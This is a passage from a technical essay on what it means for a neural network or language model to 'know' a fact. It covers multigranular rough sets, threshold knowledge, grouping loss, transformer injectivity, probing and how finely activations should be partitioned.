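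Qian, Liang and colleagues extended the theory from one partition to several in *MGRS*. An object is in the *optimistic* lower approximation if its cell lies inside the set under at least one partition, and in the *pessimistic* one if its cell does so under every partition. For p under C and Q, the optimistic lower approximation is {1,2,3,4,5} and the pessimistic one is {2,3}. The corresponding upper approximations are {1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8} and {1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9}. The *boundary* is the upper approximation minus the lower one. The optimistic boundary, {6,7,8}, contains the points where the network is ignorant under both partitions. The pessimistic boundary, {1,4,5,6,7,8,9}, contains the points where it is ignorant under at least one.

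Despite its name, the optimistic approximation is a stricter test than the common refinement. At point 7 the network knows under the common refinement that the customer has not paid, but the optimistic approximation of "not p" leaves this point out. Järvinen and Radeleczki (2020), in *The structure of multigranular rough sets*, call two partitions *coherent* if, at every point, one of the two cells containing it lies inside the other. They show that the optimistic approximation then always matches the common refinement. Coherence also makes "shares a cell in at least one partition" an equivalence relation, so the pessimistic approximation matches the common coarsening, and the four tests reduce to two.

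All nested partitions are coherent, and so are some that are not nested. For example, merging {1,2} with {3} in C and splitting {4,5,9} into {4,5} and {9} gives a partition that is coherent with C, although neither refines the other. C and Q are not coherent, because their cells cross at points 1, 2 and 7. An analyst can check for such crossings on recorded activations before deciding whether the four tests need separate reports.

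Xu, Li and Zhang (2017), in *Generalized multigranulation rough sets and optimal granularity selection*, consider the optimistic rule too loose and the pessimistic rule too strict. They propose accepting an object when its cell lies inside the set in at least a chosen share of the partitions, where the share must be more than half. With 20 clusterings and a share of 0.9, the network would need to know p in at least 18 of them. With two clusterings, any permitted share requires both, so the rule is the same as the pessimistic one.

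A threshold also has drawbacks. If the analyst includes several near-copies of one clustering, together they can determine the verdict even when a different clustering gives the opposite one. Two facts can also each meet the threshold when their conjunction does not. With three clusterings and a threshold of two, the network might know one fact under the first two and another under the last two, but know both together only under the second.

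### What the two extremes cost

The common coarsening is fragile because a single activation can join two large clusters. Suppose two runs of k-means each divide 1,000 activations into two large clusters and agree about every activation except one, which the first run puts in one cluster and the second run puts in the other. That activation links the two clusters, so the common coarsening has one cell, and under it the network knows only what is true at all 1,000 activations. The common refinement has three cells, one of which contains only the disputed activation.

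The common coarsening and common refinement of random partitions easily become trivial. *Where the Typical Set Partitions Meet and Join* (Pittel, 2000) studies partitions of n points chosen independently and uniformly at random. As n grows, the probability that the common coarsening of two or more partitions has a single cell approaches 1. For three or more, so does the probability that the common refinement puts every point in its own cell. The common refinement of two typically has a few two-point cells and no larger ones. For 10,000 points, Pittel's formulas give about 1,400 cells in a typical partition, but only about 26 two-point cells in the common refinement of two.

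The collapse into one cell takes longer when most cells are very small. *On random partitions induced by random maps* (Krachun and Yakubovich, 2016) studies partitions made by giving each of n points one of n labels at random. It takes about log n of these partitions, or about nine for 10,000 points, before their common coarsening is likely to have a single cell. This many are needed because each partition leaves a given point alone in its cell with a probability of about 0.37, and a point that is alone in every partition is also alone in the common coarsening.

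Clusterings of real activations are not random and usually agree about many pairs of points, so these results do not predict what an analyst will find. But the number of possible label combinations grows quickly as more clusterings are combined. Three clusterings with 32 cells each can divide the activations into as many as 32,768 cells, so many activations may end up alone in their cells.

### Which verdict should an evaluator report?

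For claims of knowledge, the choice depends partly on how the evaluator regards the clusterings. If they are partial views of a single local state, the full activations, then each one coarsens the true partition. One clustering that supports the claim is therefore enough, and those that don't have merely discarded the relevant distinction.

Alternatively, the clusterings may be rival proposals about which distinctions in the activations should count. The verdict at point 1 then depends on accepting C's distinction between points 1 and 7, which Q does not make. Counting a fact as known only if it is known under every clustering avoids relying on either proposal. This seems the better default, because taking the full activations as the local state makes almost every fact known at almost every point.

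*A Generalized Multigranulation Rough Set Model by Synthesizing Optimistic and Pessimistic Attitude* (2025) treats the choice as a matter of the decision-maker's attitude, which may vary with what is at stake. That is reasonable for decisions, but an evaluator's report may serve readers with different stakes, so it should show which tests each verdict passes. Each reader can then apply a stricter or looser standard as needed.

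The evaluator should also fix the family of clusterings before looking at the verdicts. Under the "at least one member" rule, a new clustering can add passing points but never remove them, so someone who keeps rerunning k-means may eventually find knowledge at almost any point. Under "every member", each added clustering can only remove points, so agreement is easy to get with a very small family.

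A claim of ignorance must hold under the common refinement, since ignorance under each clustering may disappear when the labels are combined. By these standards, an evaluator with C and Q would report knowledge at points 2, 3 and 10, report ignorance at 6 and 8, and leave 1, 4, 5, 7 and 9 undecided. The verdict at 10 also holds under the common coarsening.

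## What if a cluster is only almost uniform, or is judged from a sample?

Under the strict definition, one exception in a cell rules out knowledge, even if the customer has paid in 9,999 of the 10,000 situations that share a local state. Clusters of real activations usually contain exceptions, as those in *ReGA* did, so an evaluator who applied the strict definition would find very little knowledge. A common alternative is *threshold knowledge*. An agent has threshold knowledge of p at 90% when p is true at 90% or more of the points in its current cell.

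Threshold knowledge lacks some familiar properties of knowledge. An agent can have threshold knowledge of something false. If p is true at 95 of the 100 points in a cell, the agent has threshold knowledge of p at the other five points too. As with a threshold on the share of clusterings, several facts can also each meet the threshold when their conjunction does not. For example, three facts could each be true at 95 of the 100 points, with no exceptions in common, and all be true at only 85. Threshold knowledge can also disappear when cells split.

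### Splitting a cell can end threshold knowledge

Suppose a refinement splits the cell's 100 points into a part with 60, where p is true at all of them, and a part with 40, where p is true at 35. The whole cell passed a 90% threshold. The first part also passes, but the second fails at 87.5%. At the 35 points in the second part where p is true, the agent has lost threshold knowledge of a true fact, although its local states have become finer.

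The proof for strict knowledge does not carry over to threshold knowledge, because a fact that is true in 95% of a set can have any frequency in a small subset. In the ten-point example with a threshold of 60%, the customer has not paid at two of the three points in C's cell {6,7,8}, so the network has threshold knowledge of "not p" at all three. F splits this cell into {6,7} and {8}. The frequency of "not p" in {6,7} is 50%, so the network loses a correct verdict at point 7. Merging {6,7} with {8} would add threshold knowledge of "not p" at points 6 and 7, although merging cells never adds strict knowledge.

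Someone who relies on the verdicts is still better off with the finer cells. Suppose that acting on p gains 1 when p is true and loses 9 when it is false, so acting is worthwhile only if p is at least 90% likely. Acting at all 100 points gains 95 and loses 45, a net gain of 50. Acting only in the part that passes gains 60. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of loss for classifiers that output probabilities, and points out that a better threshold cannot remove it, because the cases that need different decisions have the same score.

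### What a split preserves

By the law of total probability, the frequencies of the parts, weighted by size, average to the frequency of the whole. In the example, 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 87.5% = 95%. In *Probably Approximately Knowing*, Zamir and Moses (2020) use this law to prove that an agent's expected degree of belief in a fact when it acts equals the probability that the fact is true when it acts.

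In their main example, Alice and Bob try to fire at the same moment, over a line that loses each message with probability 0.1. Alice sends Bob two messages. Bob fires if at least one arrives, and he replies "Yes" or "No" to tell her whether he will. Alice fires regardless of what she hears.

| Reply that reaches Alice | Probability | Her degree of belief that Bob is firing |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.891 | 1 |
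| none | 0.100 | 0.99 |
| "No" | 0.009 | 0 |

The weighted average is 0.99, which is also the probability that Bob fires when Alice does. The protocol therefore succeeds 99% of the time, even though Alice sometimes fires when she is certain that Bob won't. If she held her fire after a "No", the success rate when she fires would rise to about 99.9%.

The theorem needs an extra condition when the agent acts at random. Suppose a network tosses a coin to decide whether to answer "p". Before the toss, the fact that it will not answer "p" has a probability of 50%, but in the cases where it does answer "p", that probability is 0%. Zamir and Moses show that the two probabilities match if the local state determines the action, or if the fact depends only on what has already happened, as the customer's payment does.

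When a cell is split, the frequencies in its parts average to the frequency of the whole, so they cannot all fall below it. But the parts that reach it may be tiny, as Zamir and Moses also prove. With a 95% threshold, the cell of 100 points just passes. If a refinement moves a single point where p is true into a cell of its own, that point still passes, but the remaining 99 have a frequency of 94.9% and fail.

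A cell that clears the threshold by some margin is safer. Zamir and Moses prove that if p has a frequency of at least 1 − δε in the whole cell, then parts where its frequency is at least 1 − ε make up at least 1 − δ of the cell. For a 95% cell and a 90% threshold, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.5, so at least half of the cell is in parts that pass. If the cell has 100 points, five are exceptions. A part fails only if more than a tenth of its points are exceptions, so the failing parts together contain at most 49 points. An evaluator who wants 90% of the points to keep a 90% verdict under every possible refinement needs a frequency of at least 99% in the coarse cell.

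Refinement also never lowers average *purity*. The purity of a cluster is the share of its members that agree with its majority about p, and the average weights each cluster by its size. Average purity is therefore the share of correct guesses when p is guessed at every point by following the majority in its cell. After a cell is split, keeping the old guess in every part gives the same number of correct guesses, and changing the guess in a part with a different majority gives more. In the ten-point example, average purity is 60% both with a single cell and with the cells given by the output, 80% with C, 90% with F and 100% when every point has its own cell.

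One part can still be less pure than the whole, like the part that is 87.5% pure. Average purity can also stay the same after a split. It is 95% before and after the split into 60 and 40, because p holds in most of each part.

### Do apparently uniform groups have uneven parts?

The same problem arises with classifiers that report a confidence score. A classifier is *calibrated* if 60% of the predictions it scores at 60% are right, and likewise for every other score. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a calibrated classifier that assigns a cancer risk of 60% to a group of people. Everyone in one subgroup could have cancer, but only 20% of another. The *grouping loss* measures this unevenness, usually as the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same score.

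To look for grouping loss in real networks, they grouped inputs by confidence score and then split each group using the activations of the network's second-to-last layer, which refines a coarse partition. They tested 15 image classifiers on paintings, toys, tattoos and other unusual renderings of familiar objects. Most had substantial grouping loss, even after recalibration. One recalibrated network was strongly overconfident in one part of its activation space and underconfident in the other. They found little or no grouping loss on images like those in the training data. A language network that sorted questions by topic also had clear grouping loss on topics absent from its training, but they detected none on the other topics.

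Work on large language models has also found uneven groups. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) reports substantial grouping loss, including differences by how popular a question's subject is. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) uses models' embeddings (lists of numbers representing their inputs) to find regions of over- and underconfidence that don't show up in aggregate figures. So an evaluator should expect a cluster that is 95% uniform to have some parts that are much less uniform, especially on inputs unlike the training data.

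### What does the percentage mean?

A frequency of 95% is a probability only if each point has a weight. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014) states the standard rule that an agent assigns an event its probability conditional on what the agent knows, which is its current cell. Counting the points gives them all the same weight. In C's cell {4,5,9}, this makes the probability that the customer has paid two thirds. If the situation at point 9 arose eight times as often as each of the other two, the probability would be 20%. The strict verdict is ignorance with either set of weights, provided that none is zero.

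Even with the weights fixed, there is more than one reasonable probability space to use. In *Knowledge, Probability, and Adversaries*, a 1993 article in the Journal of the ACM, Halpern and Tuttle interpret an agent's probability as the odds at which it could safely bet, and show that these odds depend on what the opponent knows. In the earlier cell of 100 points, p is true at 95% of the points, so a bet on p that needs a 90% chance of winning to break even is a good one against an opponent who sees only the same label as the agent. An opponent who can also tell the two parts of the cell apart could offer the bet only in the part with 40 points, where p is true 87.5% of the time, and the agent would lose money on average. Against this opponent, the agent can count on no more than 87.5%. The 95% figure is therefore correct for an evaluator who samples from the whole cell, but too high if someone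 with finer information chooses the cases.

Some choices have no probability. Zamir and Moses explain that if Alice's order to fire comes from an unspecified source rather than a coin toss, then when Bob has heard nothing from her, there is no well-defined probability for him that she is firing. Halpern and Tuttle deal with such choices by fixing them in advance, as if an adversary had made them, and computing probabilities separately for each way of fixing them. An evaluator who decides how many paid and unpaid cases to put in a test set makes this kind of choice. A frequency measured on a test set with equal numbers of both may be far from the frequency in a setting where most customers pay.

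### Beliefs when cells split or merge

In *Explainable Belief Harmonization under Dynamic Epistemic Partitions*, Kostka and Chudziak (2026) study agents whose partitions change while they run, such as a camera that loses resolution in the rain. Each agent has a probability distribution over all the points. Kostka and Chudziak call the distribution *admissible* if it gives equal probability to any two points in the same cell, on the grounds that an agent cannot represent different probabilities for situations it cannot tell apart.

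Splitting cells always keeps a distribution admissible, since probabilities that are equal throughout a cell are equal throughout each part of it. Merging cells can make it inadmissible. If an agent gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to two points in separate cells and the cells merge, the two probabilities must be made equal to restore admissibility. Kostka and Chudziak do this by averaging within each new cell, which here gives 0.5 and 0.5. They prove that the result is the only admissible distribution that leaves the total probability of every new cell unchanged, and that it is the closest admissible distribution to the original, measured by squared distance. Averaging can still change the probability of a particular fact. If p is true only at the first point, the agent's probability for p falls from 0.7 to 0.5.

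The result about splitting is consistent with the loss of threshold knowledge. A distribution that gives each of the 100 points a probability of 1% is still admissible after the split into 60 and 40, and it still makes p 95% likely overall. But threshold knowledge depends on the probability of p given the agent's current cell, and that is now 100% in the cell of 60 and 87.5% in the cell of 40.

Partitions also do not require equal probabilities. Someone who cannot see how a loaded die has landed cannot distinguish the six outcomes, but may have good reason to think a six is more likely. For a network's clusters, it seems better to use conditional probability, weighting situations by how often they arise.

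### Judging a cell from a sample

The frequencies so far have been for whole cells, but an evaluator has only a sample of activations. One witness pair in the sample proves ignorance, if its labels are correct. A sample without exceptions does not prove knowledge, because knowledge requires the proposition to hold at every point in the cell, and an unrecorded point could be an exception.

If a tenth of a cluster's points are exceptions, the chance of seeing none of them in m independent samples is 0.9 to the power m, which is about 59% for 5 samples and 0.5% for 50. A finer clustering divides the same sample among more clusters, so more of them look pure by chance. The table assumes 1,000 recorded activations in clusters of equal size, with p false at a tenth of the points in every cluster, so no cluster is truly pure and splitting them adds no information about p.

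| Number of clusters | Samples in each | Chance that a cluster shows no exception | Expected number of clusters that look pure | Highest exception rate still plausible when none appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 0.5% | 0.1 | 5.8% |
| 50 | 20 | 12% | 6 | 14% |
| 100 | 10 | 35% | 35 | 26% |
| 200 | 5 | 59% | 118 | 45% |

The last column is a 95% upper bound. An evaluator who finds no exceptions in five samples cannot rule out that nearly half of the cell's points are exceptions.

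Threshold verdicts are uncertain for the same reason. Suppose the 100 points in the earlier example are a random sample from a much larger cell. Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard way to express uncertainty in a frequency, give the following ranges.

| Group | p true in the sample | 95% interval for the true frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cell | 95 of 100 | 88.7% to 98.4% |
| First part | 60 of 60 | 94.0% to 100% |
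| Second part | 35 of 40 | 73.2% to 95.8% |

Only the first part clearly passes a 90% threshold. The whole cell probably passes, and the second part could do either.

The contrast between the parts might be due to chance. If five exceptions fell at random among the 100 points, the probability that all five would land in a given set of 40 is about 0.9%, so the contrast would be good evidence of a real difference if the analyst had fixed the split in advance. But some set of 40 points will always include all five exceptions, so if the analyst had tried many splits and kept the one with the greatest contrast, that contrast would not be evidence of a real difference.

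Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2022) offer a remedy for each of these problems. They subtract an estimate of the chance variation from the naive estimate of the spread between parts, which is too high because chance alone makes small parts differ. For the split above, this correction lowers the average squared difference between the parts' frequencies and the whole's from 0.00375 to about 0.0031. The correction does not work for parts with a single sample, and they suggest aiming for about a dozen samples in each part. To avoid rewarding lucky splits, they choose the split on one half of the data and measure the frequencies on the other.

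### Choosing the number of clusters by purity

The danger is greatest when purity also determines the number of clusters. In *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis*, Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) gave language models false claims, with and without invented citations, and had another model, GPT-4.1, label the responses as hallucinated or not. They then recorded activations from many layers, reduced them to 100 principal components and clustered them with k-means.

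To choose k, they scored each cluster by the distance from its hallucination rate to 0% or 100%, whichever was nearer. A cluster with a rate of 20% scores 20, and one with 95% scores 5. They kept the k with the lowest average score. They report neither the value of k nor any test on new responses. They saw no obvious pattern in the clusters, although two seemed to have slightly higher hallucination rates than the rest.

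The score has no penalty for extra clusters. If every activation had its own cluster, every score would be a perfect 0. Small clusters also get good scores by chance. Suppose hallucination is unrelated to the clusters and affects half of the activations. Clusters of 50 would then have an average observed purity of about 56%, and clusters of five about 69%, although the true figure is 50% in both cases.

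Averaging over clusters without weighting them by size creates another problem. Suppose k-means puts nine outliers in clusters of their own and leaves the other 991 activations in one cluster, half of them hallucinated. Nine clusters score 0 and one scores about 50, so the average is about 5, which looks excellent even though almost every activation is in the evenly split cluster. This is realistic, since Wang and colleagues found that extra k-means clusters mostly captured outliers. The unweighted average can also get worse under a true refinement. Splitting the cell of 100 into 60 and 40 replaces a score of 5 with scores of 0 and 12.5, which average 6.25.

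Held-out data would correct for the part of the purity that is due to chance. Mao and colleagues could have divided the responses into three sets. They would use the first to fix the principal components, the cluster centres for each k, and each cluster's majority label. They would use the second to choose k, by assigning each new activation to the nearest centre and counting how often its label matched the majority from the first set. Computing a fresh majority from the new activations would bring the bias back, because small clusters would again look pure by chance. The final figures would come from the third set, since the chosen k may have scored well on the second partly by luck. All activations from one response would have to stay in the same set. They share a label, so splitting them up would mean testing the clusters on responses already used to build them.

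Two flaws would remain in new data collected in the same way. First, the study used five activation vectors from each hallucinated response, taken from the layers most correlated with hallucination, but 32 from each other response, one per layer. With equal numbers of responses, only 5 of every 37 vectors would come from hallucinated ones, so a cluster that mixed them at random would score 13.5 instead of 50. Second, a cluster of vectors from a layer that was rarely chosen for hallucinated responses would contain almost none of those responses, whatever that layer represented.

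Errors in the labels would have the same effect. On HaluEval, a standard test of whether models can recognise hallucinations, GPT-4.1 was right 75.2% of the time. If a quarter of the labels in the study were wrong at random, a perfectly uniform cluster would appear only about 75% pure, and most of its witness pairs would result from labelling mistakes.

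## How fine should the division be?

If a division gives every point its own cell, then at each point any network counts as knowing every fact that is true there. Real language models come close to this extreme, because two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same activations.

### One cell for each prompt

Suppose no two prompts share an activation. A deterministic network's activation depends only on the prompt, so each cell contains exactly the points where the network has received one particular prompt. The network then knows every fact that is true at all the points where its prompt occurs.

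The network can be ignorant only of what the prompt does not determine. If a customer has paid with a cheque that the firm has not yet recorded, the records look the same as if she had not paid, and no division of the activations can separate the two cases. If a network gets the same prompt in a safety test and in ordinary use, it does not know whether it is in a test. But if the test prompt has an extra space that never occurs in ordinary use, the network knows that it is in a test, even if the space has no effect on its answer.

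The finest division is therefore a good basis for claims of ignorance, because ignorance under it persists under every coarser division. The complete-history view suits impossibility proofs for the same reason. But the finest division is a poor basis for claims of knowledge, partly because every false answer to a question that the prompt settles would then contradict something the network knows, which matters when judging whether it lied.

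### Do different prompts always give different activations?

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that they almost always do in decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models. A function is *injective* if different inputs always give different outputs. Their theorem concerns the last-token state, which is the list of numbers at the prompt's final position from which the model computes its next token. It has four conditions:

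- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- Every component is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness.
- The initial parameters come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of finitely many steps of gradient descent, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Under these conditions, the probability that any two different prompts share a last-token state is zero. The proof has four steps:

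1. For a given pair of prompts, the squared distance between their states is a real-analytic function of the parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume.
2. It is not zero everywhere, because one can choose parameters by hand that copy a token on which the prompts differ into the final state.
3. Random initial parameters therefore have zero probability of making the two states equal. Since there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, this is true of all pairs at once.
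4. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend the space of parameters, but it cannot squeeze a region with volume into a set with none. So training does not create collisions.

The first three steps apply before any training, so an untrained transformer that produces gibberish has the same finest division as a trained one. By this standard, the two know the same ground facts, which is surely not what people mean when they ask what a model knows.

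The theorem may seem surprising, since several parts of a transformer discard information. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that these models are not invertible for arbitrary inputs but are invertible for suitably restricted ones. The theorem restricts the inputs to sequences of tokens.

To test the result, Nikolaou and colleagues compared the states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model they examined. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding none. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers a prompt one token at a time by trying candidates until the state matches. It recovered every token of 100 prompts from the states of the language model GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds on average. The algorithm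 needs the states at all positions in a layer. Recovery from the last-token state alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

### What limited precision changes

The theorem assumes real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision. A last-token state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so at 16 bits each it has at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so there are more possible 3,900-token prompts than states, and some prompts must share a state. Exact injectivity therefore fails for long prompts, though a user may never encounter a collision because most of these prompts are gibberish.

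von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, shows that rounding cannot cause a collision if it moves every state by less than half the smallest distance between two states. He rounded the recorded activations of several models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, he found no collisions with 8 bits per number and 1,713 colliding pairs with 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none in models whose weights had only 4 bits, but rounding the weights changes how the network computes its activations without rounding the activations themselves.

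Rounding to 4 bits divides each number's range into about 16 intervals. Even this division left the great majority of prompts in cells of their own, so an informative division has to discard far more detail.

Adding noise does not readily give a useful middle ground either. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, added Gaussian noise to the state at one layer, then measured how much the predictions changed and how often an attacker who knew the noise's distribution could pick out the right prompt. None of the 1,536 noise settings gave both moderately good predictions and moderate privacy. Noise blurs states without merging them into cells, so this result does not rule out a good coarse division.

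### Knowledge can only shrink from layer to layer

Each layer of a transformer computes its state from the state of the layer before, so if two points have the same full state at layer 8 (the same numbers at every position), they also have the same full state at layer 9. The partition by layer 8 therefore refines the partition by layer 9. By the theorem about ground facts, anything the network knows at layer 9 it also knows at layer 8, so strict knowledge cannot grow with depth.

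In an injective network, the division stays the same through all the layers. The network loses distinctions when it turns its final state into an answer, since many prompts lead to the same words.

The rule does not apply to the last position's state taken by itself. Before the first layer, that state depends only on the last token and perhaps its position, so "Has Smith paid?" and "Has Jones paid?" can share a cell. Attention then brings in information from earlier positions, so strict knowledge at the last position can grow even though the network as a whole gains none.

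### Why do clusters improve with depth?

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report scores in *Stable-RAG* that seem to conflict with this rule. They gave language models a question with five retrieved documents in each of the 120 possible orders, and clustered the last-token states at several layers. They then let the model complete its answer from the state nearest each cluster's centre, and compared that answer with its answers for the cluster's other members. The table shows the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and would be 100 if every answer matched.

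| Model | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 77.9 | 79.6 | 86.6 | 87.6 (layer 36) |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.3 | 81.3 | 82.2 | 83.9 (layer 32) |

Strict knowledge depends on which states are identical, whereas clustering depends on which are close together. A layer can move states that lead to the same answer closer together without adding any distinction between prompts.

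The four points with the output "p" illustrate this. Suppose the activation at each of two layers is a single number, and the values at the later layer are the same as in the earlier k-means example.

| Point | p | Activation at an early layer | Activation at a later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | true | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | true | 10 | 5 |
| 7 | false | 1 | 8 |
| 8 | false | 11 | 12 |

At the early layer, k-means with two clusters gives {3,7} and {6,8}, both mixed. At the later layer it gives {3,6} and {7,8}, both uniform. If the clusters are the local states, the network does not know whether p at any of the four points at the early layer, but knows at all four at the later layer. If the exact activations are the local states, it knows whether p at both layers, because the four points have different activations at each layer. The rule about depth does not apply to the clusters, because the later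 clustering is not a coarsening of the earlier one.

The scores in *Stable-RAG* measure agreement with the model's own answer, whether or not that answer is true. This agreement unsurprisingly becomes easier to read as the model gets closer to answering. The study also used only the last position, where even strict knowledge can grow.

Greater distances between states are not evidence of more information. In Llama-3.1-8B, Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distance between two prompts rose from 0.001 at the first layer to 0.620 at the last. Von Strauss attributes such growth mainly to larger activations. When he divided the distances by the activations' average size, they stayed roughly constant across layers.

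### Four candidate divisions

An analyst who wants something coarser than one cell per prompt can choose what the division should preserve.

| Division | Two points share a cell when | Which other divisions does it refine? |
|---|---|---|
| Present output | the network gives the same answer now | none in general |
| Behaviour | the network gives the same answers now and after every continuation | present output |
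| Limited decoder | a chosen decoder gives the same reading of both activations | none in general |
| Full activation | all the numbers in the full state are the same | all three |

In a deterministic network, the full activation determines the present answer, the answer after any given continuation, and the decoder's reading, so dividing states by full activation refines the other three divisions. Dividing by behaviour refines dividing by present output because the empty continuation counts as a continuation. A decoder may detect a difference that never affects behaviour and miss one that does, so its division need not be nested with the division by behaviour or the one by present output.

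Anyone can observe a network's present output without access to its internals, which is the case for dividing points by it. But how fine the division is depends on what counts as the output. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the injectivity theorem from last-token states to the model's next-token probabilities. Under the same idealised conditions, different prompts almost surely give different probabilities. Dividing points by exact probabilities is then as fine as dividing them by full activation, while dividing them by the words of the answer can be very coarse.

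Their experiments show how much information an output can carry without a reader noticing. They told a model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers, which would look ordinary to a person. They then searched for a prompt that would make the same model likely to produce those numbers. In 18 of 20 attempts, the prompt they found named the animal.

### Behaviour under every continuation

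In automata theory, two strings are *Myhill–Nerode equivalent* if, whenever the same continuation is added to both, the machine accepts both or rejects both. The equivalence classes are the states of the smallest automaton that accepts the same strings as the machine. Weiss and colleagues look for distinctions of this kind by splitting on counterexamples.

For the network in the example, a continuation could be a follow-up question. The network outputs "I don't know" at both 4 and 9. Suppose the user then asks whether the bank confirmed a transfer. If the network answers "yes" at 4 and "no" at 9, the two points belong in different cells. If it would answer every possible follow-up identically at both points, they share a cell, even if the activations differ, and the network does not know at either point whether the customer has paid.

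This division keeps every difference that could affect what the network does, discards the rest, and does not depend on a clustering algorithm. An analyst cannot try every continuation, but each additional one refines the division. Trying more continuations can therefore add to the knowledge ascribed to the network but never remove any.

A more serious problem is that a capable language model may have almost as many behavioural cells as prompts. The request "Repeat the records above" separates any two different sets of records that the model can copy correctly. An analyst can avoid this by allowing only certain continuations, such as questions about payment. The division then shows which differences in the records affect the model's answers about payment, though the analyst still has to justify the choice of questions.

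### What can a limited decoder read?

Halpern and Moses note that their definition ascribes knowledge to a processor regardless of its computing power. They add that the definition often needs to account for that power if knowledge is meant to correspond closely to the actions the processor can perform. The calculator that could not factor its 600-digit number is an example.

*Usable information*, or V-information, limits computing power by specifying a set V of permitted predictors. Let X be the activation and let Y record whether p is true. Each predictor f in V gives a probability for each value of Y. Its error is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value. Write H_V(Y | X) for the lowest error that any predictor in V can achieve using X, and H_V(Y) for the lowest error without X. The usable information is

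I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Suppose the four points in the table of two layers are equally likely, and V contains only predictors that cut the activation at one threshold and give one probability for p on each side. Without the activation, the error is 1 bit. At the early layer, the best cut separates point 3 from the rest and leaves an error of about 0.69 bits, so the usable information is about 0.31 bits. At the later layer, a cut between 5 and 8 predicts p perfectly, so the usable information is 1 bit.

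If V contained every possible predictor, the result would be 1 bit at both layers. Processing a state cannot add information in this unrestricted sense, but it can make information easier to use. Usable information can therefore rise with depth while strict knowledge stays the same or shrinks.

The decoder is often a *linear probe*, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations and is trained on labelled examples. A single probe with a yes-or-no answer divides the activations into two cells. But for any two different activations, some linear probe separates them, so the common refinement of all linear probes is the full-activation division. To limit the decoder, an analyst therefore has to fix a particular probe or require one probe to work across many new inputs.

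Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, show how much the choice of decoder matters. They gave language models a source text, a question and another model's answer, and tried to detect whether the source supported the answer. A linear probe on the activations had an AUROC (the same measure as the AUC reported for earlier detectors, where guessing scores 0.5) of 0.879 to 0.894 across four models. When they instead asked the models directly and used the probability of "Yes" as the score, the AUROC was only 0.418 to 0.728.

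The activations carried information that the direct question did not elicit. But the comparison is somewhat uneven, because the probe was trained on 15,090 labelled answers and the question used none. The probe also read the activations of a different model from the one that wrote the answer, so its success does not show that the model that wrote the answer knew it was unsupported.

### Does the network itself use what a probe reads?

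Li, Ma and Wang (2026) note in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* that a probe's accuracy depends partly on its capacity and on the experimental controls, so high accuracy does not establish what role a representation plays in the network. A complex probe may itself compute the fact from other information in the activations. Rathmayr and colleagues chose a linear probe for this reason. But even a simple probe may detect something that the network never uses.

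A more direct test is to change the part of the activation that the probe reads and see whether the network's output changes. Bell did something similar without a probe. For a middle layer of the language model Mistral-7B, he estimated the 128 directions in which a small change to the state would affect the predictions most. Removing the state's components in those directions shifted the predicted probabilities by only 0.06 nats, a unit used here for the difference between two distributions. In the larger models, keeping only those components shifted the probabilities by 5 to 10 nats. In the older GPT-2 models, removing the sensitive directions shifted the probabilities more than keeping only those directions did.

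In the newer models, the predictions were most sensitive to small changes in directions that they largely did not need. Sensitivity alone therefore doesn't show that a model uses a direction. Bell estimated the directions for these larger models from only 200 examples, and the estimates were not stable when checked on separate halves of the data.

Removing information from an activation can also mislead. If the output stays the same, the network may have used a copy stored elsewhere. If the output changes, the edit may have created a state that no prompt would produce, like the unreachable states of an extracted automaton. A convincing test would replace the relevant part of one activation with its counterpart from another prompt, predict beforehand how the answer will change, and check that answers to unrelated questions stay the same.

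An evaluator who claims that a network knows something should name the decoder or the set of continuations, and say whether there is evidence that the network uses the information. The safest basis for claiming that a network doesn't know something is that the prompt leaves the fact open. A failed probe is much weaker evidence, since a better probe might succeed.

### Hidden factual knowledge

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models have more factual knowledge internally than they express. They could not use the strict definition, because a fact such as who wrote a given book is true at every point, so a network would know it under any division. Instead, they measured how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones by pairing every right answer to a question with every wrong one and calculating the share of pairs in which the right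 answer scored higher.

They compared external scores with an internal one. The external scores used the model's probability of producing an answer or of calling it true when asked. The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's activations. They tested three models on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampling 1,000 answers per question.

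The internal score was better for all three models, by a relative average of 40%. The relative gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers improved accuracy by a relative 12% over the model's default answer.

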